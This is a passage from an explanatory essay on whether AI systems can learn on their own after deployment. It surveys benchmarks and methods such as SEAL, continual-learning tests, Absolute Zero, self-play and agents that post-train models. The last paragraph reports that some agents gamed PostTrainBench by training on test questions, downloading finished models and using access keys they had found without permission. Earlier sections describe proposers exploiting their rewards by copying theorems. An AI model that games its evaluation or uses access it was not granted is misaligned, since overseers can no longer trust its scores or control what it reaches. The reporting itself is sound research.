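They also state that people would still make the fitness function and the environments by hand. AutoML likewise depends on a target that people choose, but this fitness function scores an entire life, so it need not measure skill with contracts, just as natural selection never selected for driving. Whether the makers had prepared the agent for the law firm would depend mainly on the environments. They would have done so if the simulated lives took place in a thousand offices with odd filing systems. If the lives took place in forests and kitchens, the agent would meet Weng's condition when it learned the firm's codes, despite the handmade parts.

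### Learning with frozen weights

The obvious objection to "essentially nothing" is that the assistant needed fifteen searches in the morning and only two in the afternoon. If a new employee had done the same, we would say she had learned the filing system. Dupoux and colleagues hold that after deployment, users have to adapt a model through prompts or further training, but no user told this assistant the rules.

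This kind of improvement is called in-context learning because it comes from information in the model's current input. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on material that was unlikely to be in the models' training data. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The contexts include the laws of a fictional country, the manual of an invented product and data from experiments. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. In a check without the contexts, less than 1 percent were solved, so nearly all of that success came from the contexts.

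The same results show that the models learned poorly, solving 17.2 percent of tasks on average and only 11.8 percent in the category that requires finding patterns in data or working inside a simulated environment. That category is the closest to inferring filing rules from search results. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 percent of the requirements it checked to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements, so the models usually had the information they needed. Twelve methods for making better use of the context gave only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt.

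A model's weights can also change while it is being used. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winning entry built on test-time training, which briefly trains a network on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. It solved 24 percent of the private puzzles, although ordinary people can solve all the puzzles in the collection. Another entry, CompressARC, starts with random weights and no earlier training. It trains on a single puzzle for about twenty minutes and solves 20 percent of an older, easier set.

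It is hard to deny that CompressARC learns, since all its information about a puzzle's rule comes from that puzzle. It changes every one of its weights in the process, but it starts the next puzzle with new random weights and so retains nothing. The assistant with a notebook can still apply the filing rules on Friday, although none of its weights have changed. Weight change is therefore a poor criterion for learning, even though most people in the field would look for learning in the weights.

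Dupoux and colleagues know about test-time training and similar methods, but call them "minor variations" on a rigid system, compared with children, who learn a whole language after birth. That is a fair point about scale, but it differs from the claim that deployed models learn essentially nothing. The complaint about outsourcing is stronger, because people wrote CompressARC's learning procedure and the system can't switch to another when a puzzle requires one.

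### A model that writes its own study material

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave more of that procedure to the model. Their method, SEAL, trains a language model to produce *self-edits*, which are instructions or data for changing its own weights. In the main experiment, the model has to absorb a short passage of text so that it can answer questions about it later without seeing it:

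1. The model reads the passage and lists several implications of it. This list is the self-edit.
2. A computer briefly trains a copy of the model on the passage and the list, which gives new weights: *θ*′ ← SFT(*θ*, *SE*), where *SE* is the self-edit and SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage, which is no longer in its input.
4. The share of correct answers becomes the reward. Each passage gets five self-edits, and the one with the highest reward survives.
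5. A further round of training makes the original model more likely to write self-edits like the survivors.

Steps 1 to 3 form an inner loop, and steps 4 and 5 add an outer loop that improves how the model prepares its own study material. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with 50 passages each, using a model with 7 billion weights. They then tested it on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together.

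| Training before the questions | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and implications from the original model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the bare passage hardly helped. The small model beat the much larger GPT-4.1 slightly with single passages and more clearly with 200. In a second experiment, with coloured-grid puzzles like those in the ARC Prize, the self-edit set the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the ways of creating extra examples, such as rotating the grids. AutoML automates the same sort of choices. SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer in 72.5 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent before the outer loop's training and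 100 percent with settings chosen by people. But Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, which they had selected because a model this small could solve them with good settings.

The updates also interfered with one another. As the model changed its weights after each passage in a series, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, though the model never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so training did not discourage the model from overwriting what it had learned from the others. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing declines on earlier tasks.

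People supplied the rest: the passages, the questions and the correct answers, and with them the standard of success. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but in SEAL it can contain only training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. In the law firm, an assistant trained this way could write out the filing rules on Monday evening and have them in its weights by morning. It would no longer need anybody's questions, because those serve only to train the skill of writing self-edits. Someone would still have to give it the filing rules to study.

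### Measuring improvement over a series of tasks

Continual learning means learning new things over a long period of use while keeping what one learned before. A high score late in a series doesn't prove it, since a strong model may have been able to do the later tasks all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran every system twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once with that memory wiped before each task. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the similarly named CL-bench.) They define the gain from experience as

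gain = (*r*₊ − *r*₋)/(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₋)

where *r*₊ is the average reward with memory, *r*₋ the average without it, and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest possible. If the office assistant scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and a perfect score is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent of the possible improvement.

One of the six domains closely resembles the law firm. An agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The database has cryptic table names and lists electronics prices in cents but most other prices in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true. The other domains are software engineering, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

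| What the system keeps | Model | Gain (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| The conversation, compressed as it grows (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Automatically extracted memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| The whole conversation | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| A notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
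| A playbook updated after each task (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full conversation beats dedicated memory systems. The average rewards support this, but the gains support it less clearly. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full conversation are level, and the margins of error for the top two systems overlap. Still, the most expensive system was among the worst. Agents often stuck to wrong early guesses about the database even after being told their answers were wrong. They gained little in poker and software engineering, and least in the disease studies.

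Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first task after the environment changes, when only older knowledge can help, and plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 with the whole conversation had almost no stability, so its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. These results cover only stored notes and current input, since the benchmark has not yet tested methods that change the weights. Its task series are also fairly short, and the longest one described has 90 tasks.

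*Continual Learning Exam* uses newer models and much bigger jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders" of five assignments each. In one, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes that a company's processor design lacks, measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers, reusing its earlier results each time. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, before it can try the next assignment. The model's weights stay frozen, but the agent may carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

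The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2 percent of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7 percent and finished 28 ladders, or 23.3 percent. It passed the first level of 103 ladders, the second of 68, the third of 47, the fourth of 40 and the fifth of 28, so after passing one level it passed the next between 66 and 85 percent of the time. The low completion rate is largely the result of multiplying these rates and doesn't mean that the system got worse as it gained experience. The grading also adds some uncertainty. An AI grader agreed with people on 96.9 percent of checklist items, but if its disagreements were independent, only about 42 percent of 27-item checklists would have none.

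The larger problem is that *Continual Learning Exam* doesn't compare its results with runs in which the agent's notes are reset before each ladder. The paper acknowledges that this would be needed to find out how much the retained knowledge helped. Without that comparison, the score of 47.7 percent measures what the agent can do over a series of assignments, but not how much of that ability it learned along the way. For this reason, Asawa and colleagues' smaller benchmark is better evidence of learning.

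### Retention, accumulation and transfer

Suppose by Monday evening the assistant finds 90 percent of contracts within two searches. On Wednesday it starts on the invoices, which follow a related system, and finds 50 percent of them from the start, where a fresh assistant would find 30 percent. On Friday it finds only 70 percent of contracts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the standard names for these effects. The 20-point head start on invoices is forward transfer. The 20-point loss on contracts is forgetting, or negative backward transfer if learning the invoices caused it.

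Forward transfer and retention do not always improve together. *Physical AI* reports that on LIBERO, a benchmark for robots, plain training on one task after another sometimes produced more forward transfer than methods designed for lifelong learning, although it retained less. *PATH-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight agents that wrote code and used software tools. The immediate benefits of experience did not always last, and later experience could change earlier gains, which a single score after training would not show.

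A claim of autonomous learning needs all three properties in the following senses.

- **Retention**, as with the amnesia patient's card game, has to last only as long as the task. Monday's open conversation is enough for a week of finding contracts, but not for a job that lasts years.
- **Accumulation** means that new learning leaves the old intact or builds on it. An assistant that lost the contracts whenever it learned the invoices could learn either system but could never do the job.
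- **Transfer** separates learning from record-keeping. A list of the files found on Monday would survive until Friday and could grow every day, but it would be useless for a contract that nobody had asked for before.

Learning is autonomous only if the makers don't step in to prepare the data or retrain the system. This rules out the successor model, but notes, current input and weights can all qualify, as long as the system decides what to keep.

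A system could meet all these conditions on tasks that other people chose. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks agents on five tiers of autonomy, each requiring the ones below it. On the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what the agent learns from and when. On the second, the agent makes these decisions itself within a familiar kind of task. On the third, it does so in unfamiliar fields while keeping and transferring what it knows. On the fourth, it also designs its own investigations of a problem that someone else has posed. The agent chooses which problems to pursue only on the fifth tier. *Continual Learning Exam* places current agents such as Codex and Claude Cowork on the lowest tier, with early signs of the second.

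## Systems that generate their own training tasks

Current agents rank low on that scale, but researchers have worked since the early 1990s on systems that generate their own training tasks. How close such a system comes to choosing its own tasks depends on how much people fixed in advance.

### Rewarding an agent for learning

A reinforcement-learning agent normally gets its reward from outside, for example from the score of a game. With intrinsic motivation, the agent calculates a reward from its own learning instead. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what it will observe before each action, and its reward is the size of its prediction error. An agent in a maze heads for unexplored rooms because it can already predict what the familiar ones look like.

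Seeking out high prediction error fails when something in the environment is random. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) discusses the usual example, a "noisy TV" that shows only static. The agent can't learn to predict the exact next picture however long it watches, so its error stays high and it never leaves.

The remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in error over time:

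learning progress = earlier error − recent error

Suppose a robot can press a light switch, roll a ball at some pins or throw a die, and it predicts the result each time. Its error is the share of wrong predictions in each of two successive blocks of 100 attempts.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the switch (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
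| Rolling the ball (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Throwing the die (random) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |

A robot that can throw a die or roll a ball will throw the die forever if it is rewarded for prediction errors, because any guess about a fair die is wrong five times in six. If it is instead rewarded for improving its predictions, it will roll the ball until they stop improving and the reward falls to zero. Then it will move on to something else it can learn.

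In practice, the robot has to estimate progress from a limited number of attempts. Two blocks of 100 throws will often differ by 0.05 through luck alone, so a random activity can look learnable for a while. More seriously, progress shows only that the robot can learn something, not that it is worth learning. A robot could make steady progress at memorizing car number plates, for example. Low error was a similarly poor guide to what the hospital should predict.

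### Agents that sample their own goals

Other agents set themselves goals. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it generates both its own goals and its own learning signals. A typical agent of this kind repeats four steps:

1. It samples a goal *g* from a set of possible goals, such as "the ball is in the left corner".
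2. It acts on a policy *π*(*a* | *s*, *g*), which gives the probability of each action *a* in situation *s* when the goal is *g*.
3. A goal-achievement function *R*(*s*, *g*) measures how close it came.
4. It updates the policy and, in many versions, becomes more likely to sample goals on which it is making progress.

Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, discuss agents that explore text-based worlds without external reward. A successful agent should ignore whatever is random or unachievable and use the skills it has to learn new ones. Its goals then become gradually harder until it has mastered everything achievable.

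Teodorescu and Yuan stress the importance of how the agent represents goals. If the robot's goals are positions of the ball, it can set itself any number of them but can never decide to turn off the light. Goals written as sentences cover far more, but something has to judge whether each goal has been met. In either case, the designers usually set the range of tasks by choosing the form of the goals, without listing the tasks themselves.

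### Clune's proposal, POET and Voyager

In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed that researchers might reach general AI by automating its invention. His *AI-generating algorithms* would combine a search for architectures, a search for learning algorithms, and the automatic generation of environments to learn in. The first two resemble Zoph and Le's controller and AutoML-Zero, respectively. The third goes beyond AutoML because a new environment brings new tasks.

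POET, which Clune and others introduced the same year, is an early example of the third part. It trains a population of simulated walkers, each paired with its own terrain. POET makes small random changes to the terrains, keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and periodically moves walkers from one terrain to another. According to Hughes and colleagues, these transfers eventually produce agents that can cross terrains too difficult for direct training, because skills learned on one terrain help with the next. But people specified the physics, the possible terrain features and the reward for crossing a terrain. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its agents can solve every terrain that those features allow.

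Voyager, from 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 received a description of the player's surroundings and possessions, proposed a next task (such as making a stone pickaxe), and wrote a program to carry it out. When the program failed, GPT-4 revised it. Voyager saved working programs in a library for later programs to use. It therefore learned by storing code, without changing GPT-4's weights.

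Voyager's developers prompted it to discover as many different things as possible. Turning that broad goal into specific tasks is closer to problem formulation than anything POET does. But GPT-4's training data included a lot of writing about Minecraft, so the curriculum it generated may come as much from players' advice as from Voyager's own exploration. GPT-4 also judged whether each task was complete, so Voyager had no independent check.

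### How Absolute Zero works

SEAL writes its own training material, but people supply the passages and questions used to train it to do so. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human-written questions as well. One language model proposes programming puzzles and solves them, and its work is checked by running Python code.

Each puzzle starts from three things: a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. Suppose the program takes a list of numbers and subtracts the smallest from the largest. The input [3, 9, 4] then gives the output 6. Hiding one part of the triple produces one of three kinds of task:

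| Kind of task | What the solver sees | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 9, 4] | The output, 6 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 6 | Any input that gives 6, such as [1, 7] |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on inputs it has not seen |

For deduction and abduction, training goes as follows:

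1. The model sees a few of its own earlier tasks and a request for a different one. It writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program returns a result without an error, gives the same result both times and uses none of the forbidden packages.
3. The model tries to solve the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. The share of correct answers determines the proposer's reward. The solver's reward for an answer is 1 if it is correct, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones.
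5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights on the basis of both rewards.

For induction, the model starts from one of its earlier programs and proposes new inputs and a description.

Code suits this scheme because running a program in Python can produce a correct answer, even one that would be hard for the model to work out, so nobody has to write an answer key.

If *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

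*r*ₚᵣₒₚₒₛₑ = 0 if *r* = 0 or *r* = 1, and 1 − *r* otherwise

Zhao and colleagues estimated *r* from eight attempts:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Solve rate *r* | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

A task that the solver always or never solves earns no reward, since there is little to learn from either. Zhao and colleagues say that the formula favours moderate difficulty, but the highest reward goes to a task solved only once in eight attempts. The expected reward, which accounts for chance, fits their description better. If the solver's true probability of success is *p*, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, so the expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. This peaks at about 0.65, when *p* is roughly 0.26. A task with a true success rate of 5 percent has an expected reward of only 0.29,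 because all eight attempts fail about two thirds of the time.

### What the training achieved

Most of the experiments started from versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Zhao and colleagues trained for 500 steps and supplied only one example program, which returns its input unchanged, though they note that the model could have started without it. The "zero data" in their title refers to this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from a huge amount of human-written text and code.

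They then tested the models on three public benchmarks in programming and six in mathematics. The comparison models below also started from 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, but other groups had trained them on curated problems.

| Model | Curated training problems | Programming (%) | Mathematics (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
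| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The Absolute Zero model had the highest average, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, although several models trained on mathematics problems beat it in mathematics. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

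The 15.2-point improvement in mathematics is the most surprising result, since every training task was about code. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from what the model learned from its puzzles. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that even random rewards, or rewards only for the right format, can improve some models by bringing out abilities they already have. Llama 3.1, a weaker starting model from another company, gained only 3.4 points in mathematics. Its overall average was 19.2, below the 20.5 of a Llama model trained on human-made problems.

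Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The full method averaged 46.8 with the general Qwen2.5 model. The average fell to 43.3 when they used only deduction tasks, to 43.8 when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks, and to 45.4 when they trained only the solver. In that last version, the model still wrote all its own tasks but received no reward for choosing them well.

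*CompassPlay* (2026), a later replication with a coding model and somewhat different benchmarks, also suggests that training the proposer matters less than one might expect. Training only the solver raised programming accuracy from 46.6 to 55.0 percent, and also rewarding the proposer with the Absolute Zero formula brought it to 56.9. In mathematics, the two versions were almost equal, at 48.0 and 47.7. These differences are uncertain because there was only one run without proposer training, but most of the benefit seems to come from a large supply of checkable tasks rather than from learning which ones to propose.

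### Progress towards what?

The Absolute Zero formula gives two tasks with the same solve rate the same reward, even if one teaches a useful skill and the other is a dead end. *CompassPlay* replaces it with an estimate of learning progress. For each proposed task, a computer calculates the gradient *g*, which determines how training on that task would change the weights. It also calculates the gradient *g*ᵣₑ𝒻 for a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

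reward = (*g* · *g*ᵣₑ𝒻) / (|*g*| × |*g*ᵣₑ𝒻|)

A value near 1 means that practising the task should also improve the solver on the reference problems. A value near 0 means it should make little difference, and a negative value means it should make the solver worse at them. This reward improved accuracy over the Absolute Zero formula by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 points in mathematics, but the mathematics results varied by about as much across the three CompassPlay runs.

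The reference set consisted of 32 human-made mathematics problems with model solutions. The robot with the ball could measure progress at whatever it was doing, but measuring progress at something useful requires specifying what is useful. Here, people specified it with the 32 problems.

A second experiment, on theorem proving, used the solver's own proofs as references. The proposer was shown the theorem that each reference proved and was supposed to write a related one. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near copies of the theorem shown. Training on a copy changes the solver in the same direction as training on the original, so copies earned a high reward without adding new tasks. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

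### Doing without a verifier

Python can't check an essay or a medical diagnosis, so several successors try to do without an external verifier. R-Zero trains one model to pose questions and another to answer them, and takes the most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts give 42 and three give 45, the solver learns to answer 42, even when 45 is right. SQLM takes a vote among several solvers instead. G-Zero, designed for open-ended questions, has the model write a hint and measures how much the hint changes the solver's predictions, though a misleading hint could change them just as much. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that long training on majority votes can make the reward diverge from accuracy and end in template answers or collapse.

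In Absolute Zero, Python both decides which proposed tasks enter training and determines the reward for answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates these two jobs. In its experiments, a strict filter on tasks kept training stable with every reward tested, including one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without the filter, no reward prevented collapse. Giving the proposer access to true answers even sped up collapse when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, because the clean tasks led it more quickly to consistent but wrong answers. These systems therefore need some control over the tasks more than they need a verifier for the reward, though stable training can still produce no improvement.

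### Why self-play levels off

In self-play, a model trains on tasks or opponents that it or a copy of it produces. Many of the newer systems improve quickly and then stop. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in a coding experiment that a system can keep producing data that contains nothing new for it to learn. Their remedies include larger models and new outside sources of information.

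One cause is repetition that is hard to see. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), proposers may vary the tasks within each batch but return to the same ones in later batches, or change the wording while testing the same skill. For example, a model could write many word problems about trains, taps and painters that all reduce to adding two rates. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of R-Zero's questions stagnated early, around the time the solver stopped improving, although standard measures of word variety didn't detect it. Temporarily barring the proposer from using parts of its vocabulary raised the larger solver's results by an average of 4.4 points.

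Proposers can also learn to exploit their reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports that earlier work explained the plateau this way. Once a model has learned all it can from its data, further training mostly teaches it to imitate itself.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) tries to prevent collapse in theorem proving by using one version of a model to propose theorems, another to prove them, and a third to rate the quality of the proposals. People provide a fixed set of hard theorems, and the proposer writes easier practice theorems related to the ones the system hasn't solved. The practice therefore has a definite purpose, but it is one that people chose.

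*Explorer-Zero* (October 2026) extends the approach to longer tasks. Its proposer explores an environment and then combines several subtasks into one task, with conditions that a program can check. As the solver improves, the proposer has to explore further and combine more subtasks to earn its reward. People still provide the environment, and the training procedure discards any task that the program can't verify.

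### Task selection or an automatic practice schedule?

| System | Kinds of task that people allowed | Check on success | World | Starting model | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Crossing terrain with listed features | A reward for moving forward | Simulated physics | Untrained networks | Difficulty of the terrains it can cross |
| Voyager | Whatever GPT-4 proposes in the game | GPT-4's own judgement | Minecraft | GPT-4 | Items found and tools crafted |
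| Absolute Zero | Deduction, abduction and induction with programs | Python | Python without certain packages | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 | Nine public benchmarks |
| R-Zero | Questions whose answers can be compared | Majority vote | Text only | Open language models such as Qwen3 | Public reasoning benchmarks |

A sceptic could say that these systems only automate the order of practice. In Absolute Zero, people decided the form of every task and what counts as a correct answer, and the proposer only supplies the next exercise. Experiments that removed parts of the method give this view some support. Removing two of the three human-designed task types lowered performance by 3.5 points, whereas not training the proposer lowered it by 1.4.

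But a schedule arranges existing exercises, and the model in Absolute Zero proposed programs that nobody had written. Zhao and colleagues describe it as exploring which tasks to learn from as well as how to solve them. The model creates a task when it writes a program, even though Python's rules already define the set of possible programs, just as a novelist creates a story even though the set of possible sentences is already defined.

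Absolute Zero selects its own tasks, but only within a domain that people chose. The sceptic is right about its selection standard, which is how often the current solver fails. This is better than Trane, which had no way to rank its thousand questions about Walmart, but Absolute Zero would still select a pointless puzzle over a useful program whenever the puzzle was harder. Etzioni's teenager practises parallel parking because she wants to drive, and would stop if she moved to a city where nobody needed a car. Nothing comparable would make Absolute Zero switch from one kind of task to another.

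The restriction on tasks also matters for premise 2. Absolute Zero never has to turn a vague purpose into a target and a measure of error, because its three kinds of task already include both. Voyager partly does this when it decides which "different things" to discover in Minecraft. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, calls self-play the closest existing form of training to an autonomous curriculum and says it works especially well where a program can check answers. Such programs exist for only a small part of what a capable adult can learn.

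### What a system without the fence would have to show

Hughes and colleagues offer a definition that could help to identify such a system. They call a system *open-ended* for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. These things, which they call artifacts, could be tasks, designs or successive versions of an agent. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts. The definition has two conditions:

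- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* such that the expected value of *ℓ*(*t*, *T*′) is greater than that of *ℓ*(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, the expected value of *ℓ*(*t*′, *T*) is less than that of *ℓ*(*t*, *T*).

In other words, some later artifact is always harder to predict from what the observer knows now, but seeing more of the earlier ones always helps. Suppose an observer who has studied a system's first 10 tasks predicts task 200 with an error of 0.5 and task 1,000 with an error of 0.8. After the observer has studied 100 tasks, the errors fall to 0.3 and 0.6. These four numbers satisfy both conditions. Television static fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned its statistics, because the remaining error never rises. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition,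 because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of new aircraft designs, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find none of them new. Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the most important for AI research. They also allow for open-endedness over a limited period. AdA, an agent that trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated world, kept acquiring surprising new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty started to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. A huge number of tasks is therefore not enough to sustain novelty if they are all variations on a few themes.

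Experiments can only show that a system meets the novelty condition for a limited period. The plateaus in self-play show that systems can fall short of it quite early. To meet it, a version of Absolute Zero would have to keep producing new kinds of problems, not just longer programs or different numbers, after people had studied its earlier ones.

Even open-endedness would not be enough, because a system can be open-ended within a narrow domain. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But people had chosen Go and its rules, and AlphaGo could not take up anything else. Their definition concerns what a system produces, regardless of who chose its domain. A system that could learn arbitrary tasks on its own would also have to move into domains its makers had not prepared and work out what counts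 as success there. For example, it might go from solving programming puzzles to forecasting hospital infections, where it would have to decide which cases to count and find a way to check its forecasts when no program could supply the answers.

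## AI agents that build and train models

Absolute Zero's tasks come with a program that can check the answers. People who build models for a living usually start instead with a request, some data and a deadline. Language-model agents now do a growing share of this work. An agent that can also work out what the request should mean goes beyond AutoML, which cannot start until someone has formulated the problem.

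### How an agent trains a model

Suppose the hospital gives an agent its records, a computer and a one-page brief that asks for a forecast of unplanned returns within thirty days. The work then goes in a loop:

1. The agent reads the brief and looks through the files.
2. It writes a program that prepares the data, trains a model and measures the error on patients held back from training.
3. The harness runs the program and sends back the output, including any error messages.
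4. The agent reads the output, decides what to change and rewrites the program.
5. When the time runs out, it hands in the predictions of its best version.

AutoML also has an outer loop that compares trained models, but it can change much less between models than an agent can. An agent's search covers any program it can write, so it can change the data and the features too. Suppose the first model is almost perfect on the held-back patients. Auto-WEKA would return it. A good agent would treat the result as a likely error, trace it to billing codes that reach the database only after discharge, and remove them. It might then count each patient's admissions over the past year, which no column records, or download the local influenza figures.

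The score stays fixed. If *P* is a program, *S*(*P*) is the score of what the program hands in and *B* is the budget, the agent is looking for

best *P* = argmax of *S*(*P*) over all programs *P* with cost(*P*) ≤ *B*

Each *P* contains its own learning problem, with a target, data and loss function, and the agent may change any of them. For example, it could train the model on returns within sixty days to get more examples, even though *S* counts only those within thirty. But whoever wrote the brief sets *S*. An agent can try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to its past trials, whereas the agent relies mostly on what its language model has learned from people's code and papers about which changes tend to help.

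### Three tests with a fixed score

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. Engineers picked the competitions by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025). An agent gets the original problem description, the data and 24 hours to hand in a file of predictions. Grading code then checks the file against the human leaderboard to see whether it would have earned a medal. A person could solve some of the competitions in under two hours, while others would take more than ten (*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, 2026).

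In 2024, the best system, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9 percent of the competitions. Models have improved greatly since then, so this figure is a historical baseline. Later progress is hard to attribute because *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the same model's performance can vary dramatically between harnesses. A higher score may therefore reflect better human engineering around the model. Past competitions are also public, and Chan and colleagues examined whether models had benefited from having them in their training data.

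MLE-bench gives the agent only problems that people have already picked out, so it does not test the selection that Trane left to people.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) leaves more of the work to the agent. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues a text, into a useful assistant. The agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, a way to run the evaluation and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes the agent's job as finding or creating the training data, choosing a method and improving the model. The best agent in the original tests averaged 23.2 percent, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the models averaged 51.1 percent.

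*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives more recent results for one base model, Qwen3-4B. These are the scores on five of the seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
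| HealthBench (health questions) | 0.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79 percent of the gap between the base model and the developers' version. The agents have an advantage in this comparison because they train for one benchmark at a time, while the developers' version has to be good at many tasks. But they get only ten hours on one processor, which is very little for this kind of work.

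Some agents in the original tests cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. All of these raise *S* without showing whether the agent can train a model, which is what people chose *S* to find out. People have to add rules to make *S* serve that purpose, much as the hospital had to consider patients who die at home.

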